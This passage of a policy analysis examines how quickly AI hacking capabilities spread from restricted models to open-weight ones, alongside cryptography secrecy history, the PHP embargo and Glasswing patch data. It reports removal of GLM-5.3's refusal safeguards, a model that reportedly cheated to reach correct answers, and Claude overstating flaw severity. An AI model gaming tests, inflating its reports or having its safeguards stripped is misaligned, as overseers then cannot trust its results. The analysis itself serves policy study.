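The closest evidence comes from simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks that Anthropic gave to several models. The open models typically performed better than Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, and worse than Mythos-class models. This ranking doesn't measure the lag in months, and it would be a mistake to use the cyber figure instead. Developers can automatically test how well a model finds software flaws and train it on the results, while a biological experiment takes days and needs a laboratory. Skills that depend on feedback from such experiments may therefore spread more slowly than cyber skills, but knowledge already in textbooks and papers may spread just as fast.

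### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The dates are clearest for the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. No public model was much good at this before April 2026. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures the skill on 41 known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the test's top level on 21 of them. No other model had reached that level on any flaw with the same set-up, though one did so on two flaws with the help of special software.

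Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 14 August, 129 days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. The delay lasted two weeks, so anyone could download GLM-5.3 about 143 days, or a little under five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

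*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then compared the two models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had solved none of these tasks.

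Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments think open models are dangerous. Still, the result reflects poorly on Anthropic's own policy, since it means the restriction kept this skill scarce for less than five months. Anthropic also says its findings broadly match CAISI's.

ExploitBench covers only one component of one browser, which is a better reason for caution. The test is public and appeared after Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 with it in mind, while Anthropic could not have done so for Mythos Preview. Nothing in the results shows that Z.ai did this, and practice on old flaws would not fully explain how GLM-5.3 performed when Anthropic's researchers tried it on current software. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working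 attack.

By then the closed models had improved too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and that Mythos 5, from June, scored 78.0. These percentages are much higher than 50 in 410 because they apparently include credit for partial progress. CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. Scores from different testers are not strictly comparable, but these suggest that Z.ai closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

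### Where open models still fall short

GLM-5.3 did less well at long operations. It completed three of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to complete such scenarios, in December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind closed models, nearly twice its lag on ExploitBench.

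Other open models were further behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fully solved none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks when British and American government testers ran it, while the top closed models averaged 20. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero in Anthropic's tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The lag was therefore under five months because of one company, Z.ai. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, the lag would have lasted until another open developer caught up.

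For the same reason, one company can end the delay for everyone. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests, but this added very little time. Several developers published versions with weakened refusals within days of the release, and Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, depending on the method. Governments also had little say. The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models reportedly does not cover open models so far.

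### Why followers catch up so fast

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a given sum of money buys a better model every year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown identify two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that developers who could already reach that level can go beyond it. Capabilities therefore spread continually while the biggest spenders stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, which gives everyone else some warning.

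Epoch's index fits this account. Open models trailed the leading models by about 7 points in the October 2025 estimate and 8 in the May 2026 estimate, although both groups had improved a great deal. The steady gap may reassure a developer trying to stay ahead, but it does not keep terrorists from eventually reaching the fixed level of capability that Toner worries about.

A follower can nearly match a leading model with much less computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, the open model Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of the computing that went into GPT-5, and it scored 148 against GPT-5's 150 less than six months later. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the difference may come from distilling a leader's model rather than from better training methods.

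A follower may not need to train a new model from scratch. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the long initial run. If that is right, several developers may already have a general model that is one round of post-training away from a dangerous skill. Watching for huge new training runs would not reveal when they do that extra training.

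### What falling costs do to a delay

Running a model gets cheaper even faster than training one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves about every 3.2 months, and work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. Even during a lag of four to seven months, the cost would fall by 57 to 78 per cent. A capability that only a rich organisation could afford to use heavily when it first appeared may be affordable for many more people by the time it is openly available.

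The 13-fold figure is an average across tests and doesn't measure the cost of building a model. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At constant chip prices, a training run that costs $1 million would cost about $167,000 a year later, and the cost would halve roughly every 4.6 months. Training costs affect how soon another developer can match a capability, while running costs affect how many people can use it, and on what scale, once the weights are public.

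AISI paid about $85 for one full attempt at its simulated network attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Those prices are for models on rented or hosted computers, which a group hiding from the police may not want to use. According to Tom's Hardware, running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes far more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 study that found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who uses only their own ordinary equipment may therefore have to wait up to a year for a capability that others can download after five months.

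## Can a discovery be withheld when others can make it too?

A developer that restricts a model also has to decide what to do with anything the model has already discovered. A finding is easier to keep secret than a model at first, because the few people who know about it can choose not to mention it. But someone else can make the same discovery and end the secret without any theft or leak. In cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, several discoveries have known dates for both the secret discovery and the public one, so the delay between them is easier to measure than it was for nuclear weapons.

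### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to write to each other in code had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography gives each person two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) credits the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published it in November 1976.

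James Ellis had already shown, in a secret paper in January 1970, that such a system was possible in principle. He worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. For nearly four years nobody there could find mathematics that would make it work. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening, working in his head because he could not write down secret work at home. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another method. In 1977 three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) independently found Cocks's system, now called RSA. GCHQ revealed this work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

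The idea therefore stayed out of public view for nearly seven years, and Cocks's method for about three and a half. GCHQ seems to have gained little from the delay, since there is no public sign that it made much use of the discovery. Public-key cryptography mainly protects messages, so the secrecy denied everyone else that protection, though an agency that reads foreign messages may have counted this as a benefit.

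### IBM and the sixteen-year secret

In 1974 IBM researchers were designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard. They discovered a general way of attacking such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened their design against it. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, already knew the method. After talks with the agency, IBM kept the method secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a technique that worked on many ciphers, and so reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

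The secret lasted about 16 years, until two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method in 1990. They noticed that the American standard resisted it unusually well, which suggested that the designers had known about the method. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, which probably explains much of the delay.

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret did harm. In 1987 a Japanese telecommunications company published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be very weak against the method. Its designers might have avoided this weakness if they had known of differential cryptanalysis. IBM's refusal to explain its design choices also led critics to suspect for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard.

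### Asking academics to wait

By the late 1970s academics were regularly publishing research on cryptography, which worried the NSA. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society of engineers that presenting such research at an international conference could break arms export laws. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for some months while it took legal advice. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew it within two months, after protests.

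The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that authors send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for a paper to be changed or withheld, but authors could refuse. Davida, who was in the group, dissented. The arrangement resembled Breit's committee of 1940, except that authors no longer had a war as a reason to cooperate.

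A 1989 case showed the weakness of voluntary withholding. Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox complied. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

| What was secret | Who kept it | Length of the delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ | Nearly 7 years, 1970 to 1976 | Rediscovery at Stanford |
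| The method later called RSA | GCHQ | About 3½ years, 1973 to 1977 | Rediscovery at MIT |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years, 1974 to 1990 | Rediscovery in Israel |
| The RSA paper, in full | MIT | Some months in 1977 | Legal advice that MIT could send it out |
| Papers under the 1981 scheme | Authors, at the NSA's request | No fixed length | The author's decision or, for Merkle's paper, a leak |

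### What the laboratories found in 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

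Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported their account. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, he told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, and he too saw no immediate danger.

The remedy is to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break much of today's encryption. The two companies say the post-quantum standards that the US government has adopted rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that American and British authorities want the move finished by the start of 2031. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has this protection. Cloudflare,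 which carries and protects traffic for many websites, brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

Those defenders needed a warning, but the warning also helps attackers. Anyone who reads the statements learns that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics and that current AI can find them. The NSA put on its website roughly what Flerov had to infer from missing journal articles. The reassurances also narrow the search by identifying which standards are unaffected. Defenders' responses can reveal more. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that, the day after the NSA's warning, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from one method. They may have had other reasons, but anyone looking for the weaknesses is likely to start with that method.

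Such information can help a great deal. Cocks solved in one evening a problem his colleagues had failed to solve for years. His training in the right branch of mathematics accounted for much of his speed, but Ellis had also told him exactly what to look for and proved that it could exist.

Two companies found weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that a third could too. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because it is not clear from the statement whether they found the same ones, and without dates outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were. A rival would also need a model of similar ability. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in cyber skills, but there is no such measurement for cryptographic mathematics. Still, a rival with a good enough model can run many copies of it on the problem at once, so GCHQ's three and a half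 years are probably a poor guide, and it would be unwise to count on the secret lasting until 2031.

Even a short delay has some value for messages that people have already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. New encryption cannot protect those copies, but the longer the method for breaking the old encryption stays secret, the older and less useful the information will be when adversaries can read it.

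### The PHP embargo

People who know of a software flaw usually agree to keep it secret only until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. In 2026 an embargo covered two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes how the flaws were found. Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July at the request of the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The Foundation had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but had not worked out how it could be exploited or fixed. A Calif researcher found a way to exploit it on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers did so later the same day. Another security firm, Wiz, then independently found an additional flaw.

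The 11 August coincidence is not really independent rediscovery, because Calif and OpenAI were partners using the same company's tools on the same software. Wiz's discovery is better evidence, although it concerned a different flaw.

The Foundation planned to release the fix on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays its account of what went wrong, and Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes what Amazon and Cloudflare saw. In universal time, the events were:

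- **17 October:** someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy computer that Amazon runs to observe attackers.
- **20 October, about 15:00:** the flaws' catalogue numbers begin to spread online, without technical details.
- **About 20:00:** Calif publishes a video of a working attack by mistake. It deletes the video, but copies spread.
- **21 October, about 02:00:** Amazon sees the first of several working attacks that day.
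- **07:41:** Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix in advance, publishes software containing it, more than six hours early.
- **14:00:** the Foundation releases the fix for everyone, a day ahead of its original plan.

The embargo had lasted 71 days from Calif's discovery, or 67 if it effectively ended with the attempted attack on Amazon's decoy. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Information about them may have leaked, or someone may have rediscovered them, since other people were using AI to search for flaws in widely used software.

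The first public leak happened by accident, when a consultant who wanted to alert other PHP users posted the catalogue numbers on a forum. He later said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. OpenAI had spent two months coordinating researchers, PHP's maintainers, security companies and government agencies. They all had good reason to know, but each additional person made such a misunderstanding more likely.

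24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he released the fix early because he believed attacks had already begun. Others in the group disputed his evidence. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the Foundation's announcement, which suggests he was right about the attacks. But the Foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's version to work out the flaws while most websites still had no fix. Lorenc said that how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo is a grey area, but a group can at least discuss the question before it starts sharing a fix.

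The damage was smaller than people feared. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* quotes the Foundation's director as saying that nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix. This is consistent with Amazon's account if the early attempts failed or reached only decoys. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit on real websites. The embargo gave the maintainers time to write a difficult repair, but its disorderly end left many organisations only hours to prepare. Some, including London's Metropolitan Police, took their websites offline.

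### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Computer security researchers often argue that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer, because criminals would find it anyway and defenders need to know about it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that is true. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and use it. Publication most helps people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves.

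How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether a good solution exists, how many more people would work on one if they knew of the problem, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publishing a software flaw tends to help them because programmers can often repair it within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and computers can install the repair automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Publication did much less for defenders in that case because there was no simple remedy short of replacing the systems. Shevlane and Dafoe treat nuclear research as the extreme case, where publication helps defenders least. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country build shelters.

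The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 fall between the software flaw and the master key. A remedy exists, but organisations will need years to install it everywhere. Most defenders can start installing it without knowing how the attack works, whereas an attacker needs the method. This supports the two companies' decision to disclose that the weaknesses existed but withhold the details.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, wants more openness than that. It asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such records would help experts judge the replacements, and a list of the systems that resisted would help defenders far more than a list of those that failed. A reader might still learn something from which systems were missing from the list.

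The Goldilocks zone suggests that a mathematical paper alone would help terrorist groups little, since most could not turn it into a working attack. Much less skilled groups could use a finished tool. After the PHP fix came out, the attempts Cloudflare saw rose from thousands to hundreds of thousands within two hours, presumably because others had by then shared working attacks that took little skill to use. An AI model that can turn a paper into a tool widens the zone in the same way.

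Shevlane and Dafoe argued that scientific discoveries are normally harder to make than software flaws are to find, so attackers are less likely to make them independently. AI weakens that assumption, because if a model can do the mathematics, anyone with a similar model may be able to repeat it. Their paper also rejects the excuse that someone else will soon publish anyway. If every researcher reasons that way, everyone publishes, so the paper asks researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic managed to follow such a rule together, but they were only two companies with the same government, whereas Szilard's pact ended after a single refusal from Paris.

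### The request for a pause

The NSA reportedly wanted to limit the research as well as its publication. It is said to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, except in small, tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to a question about the report from the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' joint statement suggested that they were continuing the research.

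There is a reasonable case for the request. Each weakness that researchers find is another secret to protect from leaks, and fewer researchers would mean fewer people who could pass something on by mistake.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades trying to break it in the open. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would restrict researchers who report what they find but not adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, and the AI companies, which cite her article, have their own reasons to continue the research.

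A pause might still help even if adversaries carried on. If the two companies are well ahead, their work may be making the dangerous findings arrive sooner, and their results may leak. But Goldwasser's argument is strong for cryptography that people have not yet adopted, because finding a weakness at that stage does almost no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The weakness affected no production system, so Anthropic could publish everything. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still choosing its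 new methods.

The same is true of the standards everyone is now moving to. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. Anthropic found no practical threat, but the results lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. If there is a worse problem, it is much better to find it before the move is complete, and a broad pause would make finding it in time less likely.

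Secrecy caused trouble even with these largely harmless papers. Anthropic had shared them privately with outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Within ten days there were rumours that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. One person who had been briefed posted a paper's scrambled title, and someone unscrambled it the next morning. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes that commentators had waited for the disclosure. Some mathematicians instead blamed Anthropic for keeping quiet about a result that posed no danger. Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA's warning revealed that there were other findings, which the companies considered too dangerous to publish.

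## What can be done with the delay, and has it been done?

Whether restricting Mythos Preview did lasting good depends on what software makers, network operators and governments managed to do in the five months before late August 2026, when GLM-5.3, a comparable model, became available for anyone to download.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer can begin before the lag does, as soon as people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do. She therefore sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers and governments can delay the capability's wide availability through limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for some months. Researchers can also get better at forecasting particular dangers, so that preparations start sooner, which is why she welcomes uplift trials. Better forecasting has the advantage of not requiring anyone to give up access to a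 useful model.

Much of the preparation she has in mind doesn't require the restricted model. Companies that run critical infrastructure could learn what AI-driven attacks will look like and change their practices. Governments could plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Early access matters more for another of her examples, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them.

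In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues sort such measures by when they interrupt the harm. *Avoidance* makes an attack harder or less worthwhile to attempt, *defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage after a success. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples include international agreements on justice, AI-assisted network defence, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair. They expect these measures to matter more over time, because controls on who has a capability weaken as it gets cheaper.

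### A bank and an attacker

Defenders have to spend money to make use of a head start. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker does, and they set the bank's liability, which is how much of the harm from a breach it has to pay for.

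The head start lets the bank find and fix flaws before an attack can begin. Liability gives it a reason to use that time, because a bank whose customers bear most of the loss might otherwise do too little, however long it had.

Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best, though, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry to find one first. Some of the bank's extra spending then only offsets the attacker's extra speed, and the spending can exceed the harm it prevents. The attacker is shut out during the head start, so stronger incentives can work then without this drawback. Gans finds that the best level of liability therefore never falls as the head start gets longer, and that full liability is best when the head start is long enough.

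But a long head start also keeps the model from everyone else who could benefit from it. If wide access is very valuable, a shorter head start with weaker liability can be better. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it immediately. Roughly, immediate release makes sense if the benefits lost by waiting would outweigh the harm the repairs would prevent, and withholding makes sense if no head start of acceptable length would reduce the harm enough. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the head start need not get longer.

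Gans derives his results for a bank that starts with little exposure to attack, and a bank can repair its own software. His results are harder to apply to open-source software, which volunteers often write and give away. A volunteer cannot pay for a breach at a bank that uses the code. Liability would have to fall on the companies that use the code, which would then have a reason to fund repairs.

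The benefit of a head start depends heavily on how fast defenders fix flaws, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker who gets the model has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. If nobody has fixed anything, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. After a five-month head start, defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws every two months have 18 per cent of the flaws left, while those who take ten months to fix half have 71 per cent left.

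| Speed of repair | Flaws left after 5 months | Attacker's chance of finding at least one | Flaws left after 10 months | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 100 | 99% | 100 | 99% |
| Half every ten months | 71 | 97% | 50 | 92% |
| Half every two months | 18 | 60% | 3 | 15% |

Five months of restriction barely help the slow team against an attacker who needs only one flaw, and another five months add little. The fast team benefits a lot from both periods, but it still needs a little over eleven months to get the attacker's chance of success below 10 per cent, because it can leave no more than two flaws unrepaired. Partial repair helps more if the harm depends on how many flaws the attacker finds. On average, that number falls from 5 to 0.9 against the fast team and to 3.5 against the slow one.

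The calculation treats flaws as equally easy to find, but attackers and defenders with similar models may well find the same ones. According to Hackaday, the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, report several cases in which AI tools found a flaw that a different researcher later found independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If such overlap is common, repairs protect people better than the calculation implies, and a known, unrepaired flaw is more dangerous.

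### What Glasswing found and what people fixed

On 22 May, six weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

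More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard that tracks each suspected flaw, or candidate, towards a repair. Outside security firms check whether candidates are real, and Anthropic or the firms then report confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers also ask for unchecked reports. The last count on the dashboard is the number of flaws that maintainers have patched, though users may not have installed the patches. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

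| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its count of reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), but they allow a rough estimate of speed. Even if every patch since May had repaired a flaw that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers would have fixed only about 35 per cent of the flaws outstanding in May in more than five months. At that rate, fixing half takes about eight and a half months, which is close to the slow team's pace in the example. Maintainers may be fixing genuine flaws faster than this,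 because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic says it probably misses some patches.

In May Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were less than 90 days old, the time finders usually allow for a fix. That explanation no longer applies to the May reports, which had all passed 90 days by late August. Its other explanation has held up better: maintainers have too few people to check reports and write fixes, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

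Companies that own their code can move much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This suggests that many open-source projects needed staff more than exclusive access to a better model. In March, seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers handle reports of flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. That is about an eighth of the value of the free use that Anthropic offered Glasswing's members.

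### Doubts about the numbers

The security expert Bruce Schneier was glad that Glasswing was finding flaws but thought there was "something fishy about the data", because almost nobody had patched them and Anthropic was withholding the details. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was turning flaws into working attacks, which is more dangerous than finding them but isn't the skill maintainers most need.

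Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). In September, he found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. He also found that Claude exaggerated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is a drawback of holding findings back while people check them.

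By November the ledger listed 217 fixed flaws, an increase of only 15, while the dashboard's count had risen by 208. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, so delayed publication may explain some of the gap, but the company had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) appeared. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

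Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by then and examined 34. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's dashboard lists the share of genuine findings as 94.2 per cent, but that figure covers only findings the outside firms had reviewed. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers see no need to fix. Sending reports unchecked saves Anthropic's reviewers time but shifts the work of checking to maintainers.

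Garrity's criticism applies to the open-source scans, but the results from large companies look better. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, used to fix about 100 flaws a month. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, and it credits AI for the increase, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Those three months account for about two-thirds of the roughly 5,100 fixes it had shipped that year. Most of the fixes therefore reached customers after GLM-5.3 was available to attackers.

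The number of repairs is also a poor measure of how much harm they prevent, because attackers use very few flaws. Researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws in 2026 up to mid-November, and only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws under attack. Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, discussed VulnCheck's finding that the number of exploited flaws had not grown in the first half of the year. No open model yet had Mythos Preview's skills in that period, so the finding would be the same whether the restriction had worked or the danger had been smaller than people feared.

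### October 2026

The quiet ended in October, which some security specialists called "Black October". Besides the disorderly repair of PHP, several other serious problems became public within a week. The security company Hacktron (2026) reviewed what had happened by the end of the month.

| Product | Fix or containment | Attacks known by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, used by most websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts; one campaign took over 24 firewalls |
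| Brotli, which compresses web data | 21 October | US government listed it as under attack; few details public |
| Plex, for home media servers | Early August | Attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, for storing and managing code | 12 and 21 October, for two flaws | Attempts on the first flaw, none reported on the second |
| eMudhra, which certified websites as genuine | 17 October | None confirmed |

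AI did not cause everything in the table. The eMudhra emergency arose because the company had generated secret keys so badly that, since April 2025, anyone could have worked them out. The Plex attacks began more than two months after the fix was released and about a day after someone published an account of the flaws. A longer head start for Plex's developers would not have helped customers who didn't install the fix.

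People installed the PHP fix much faster. According to the security firm Wiz, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67 per cent in a week. Nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine, which is all an attacker needs. Some could not easily tell they were affected, because PHP is also built into firewalls and other products that their owners do not think of as PHP servers. The Linux project Alpine made two mistakes while updating GitLab and was still exposed after it thought it had installed the fix.

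Attackers had also begun to use AI agents on a large scale. ARTEX, a free program published in July for authorised security tests, directs a team of agents through an attack with little human help. Microsoft said Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations and tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 companies. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

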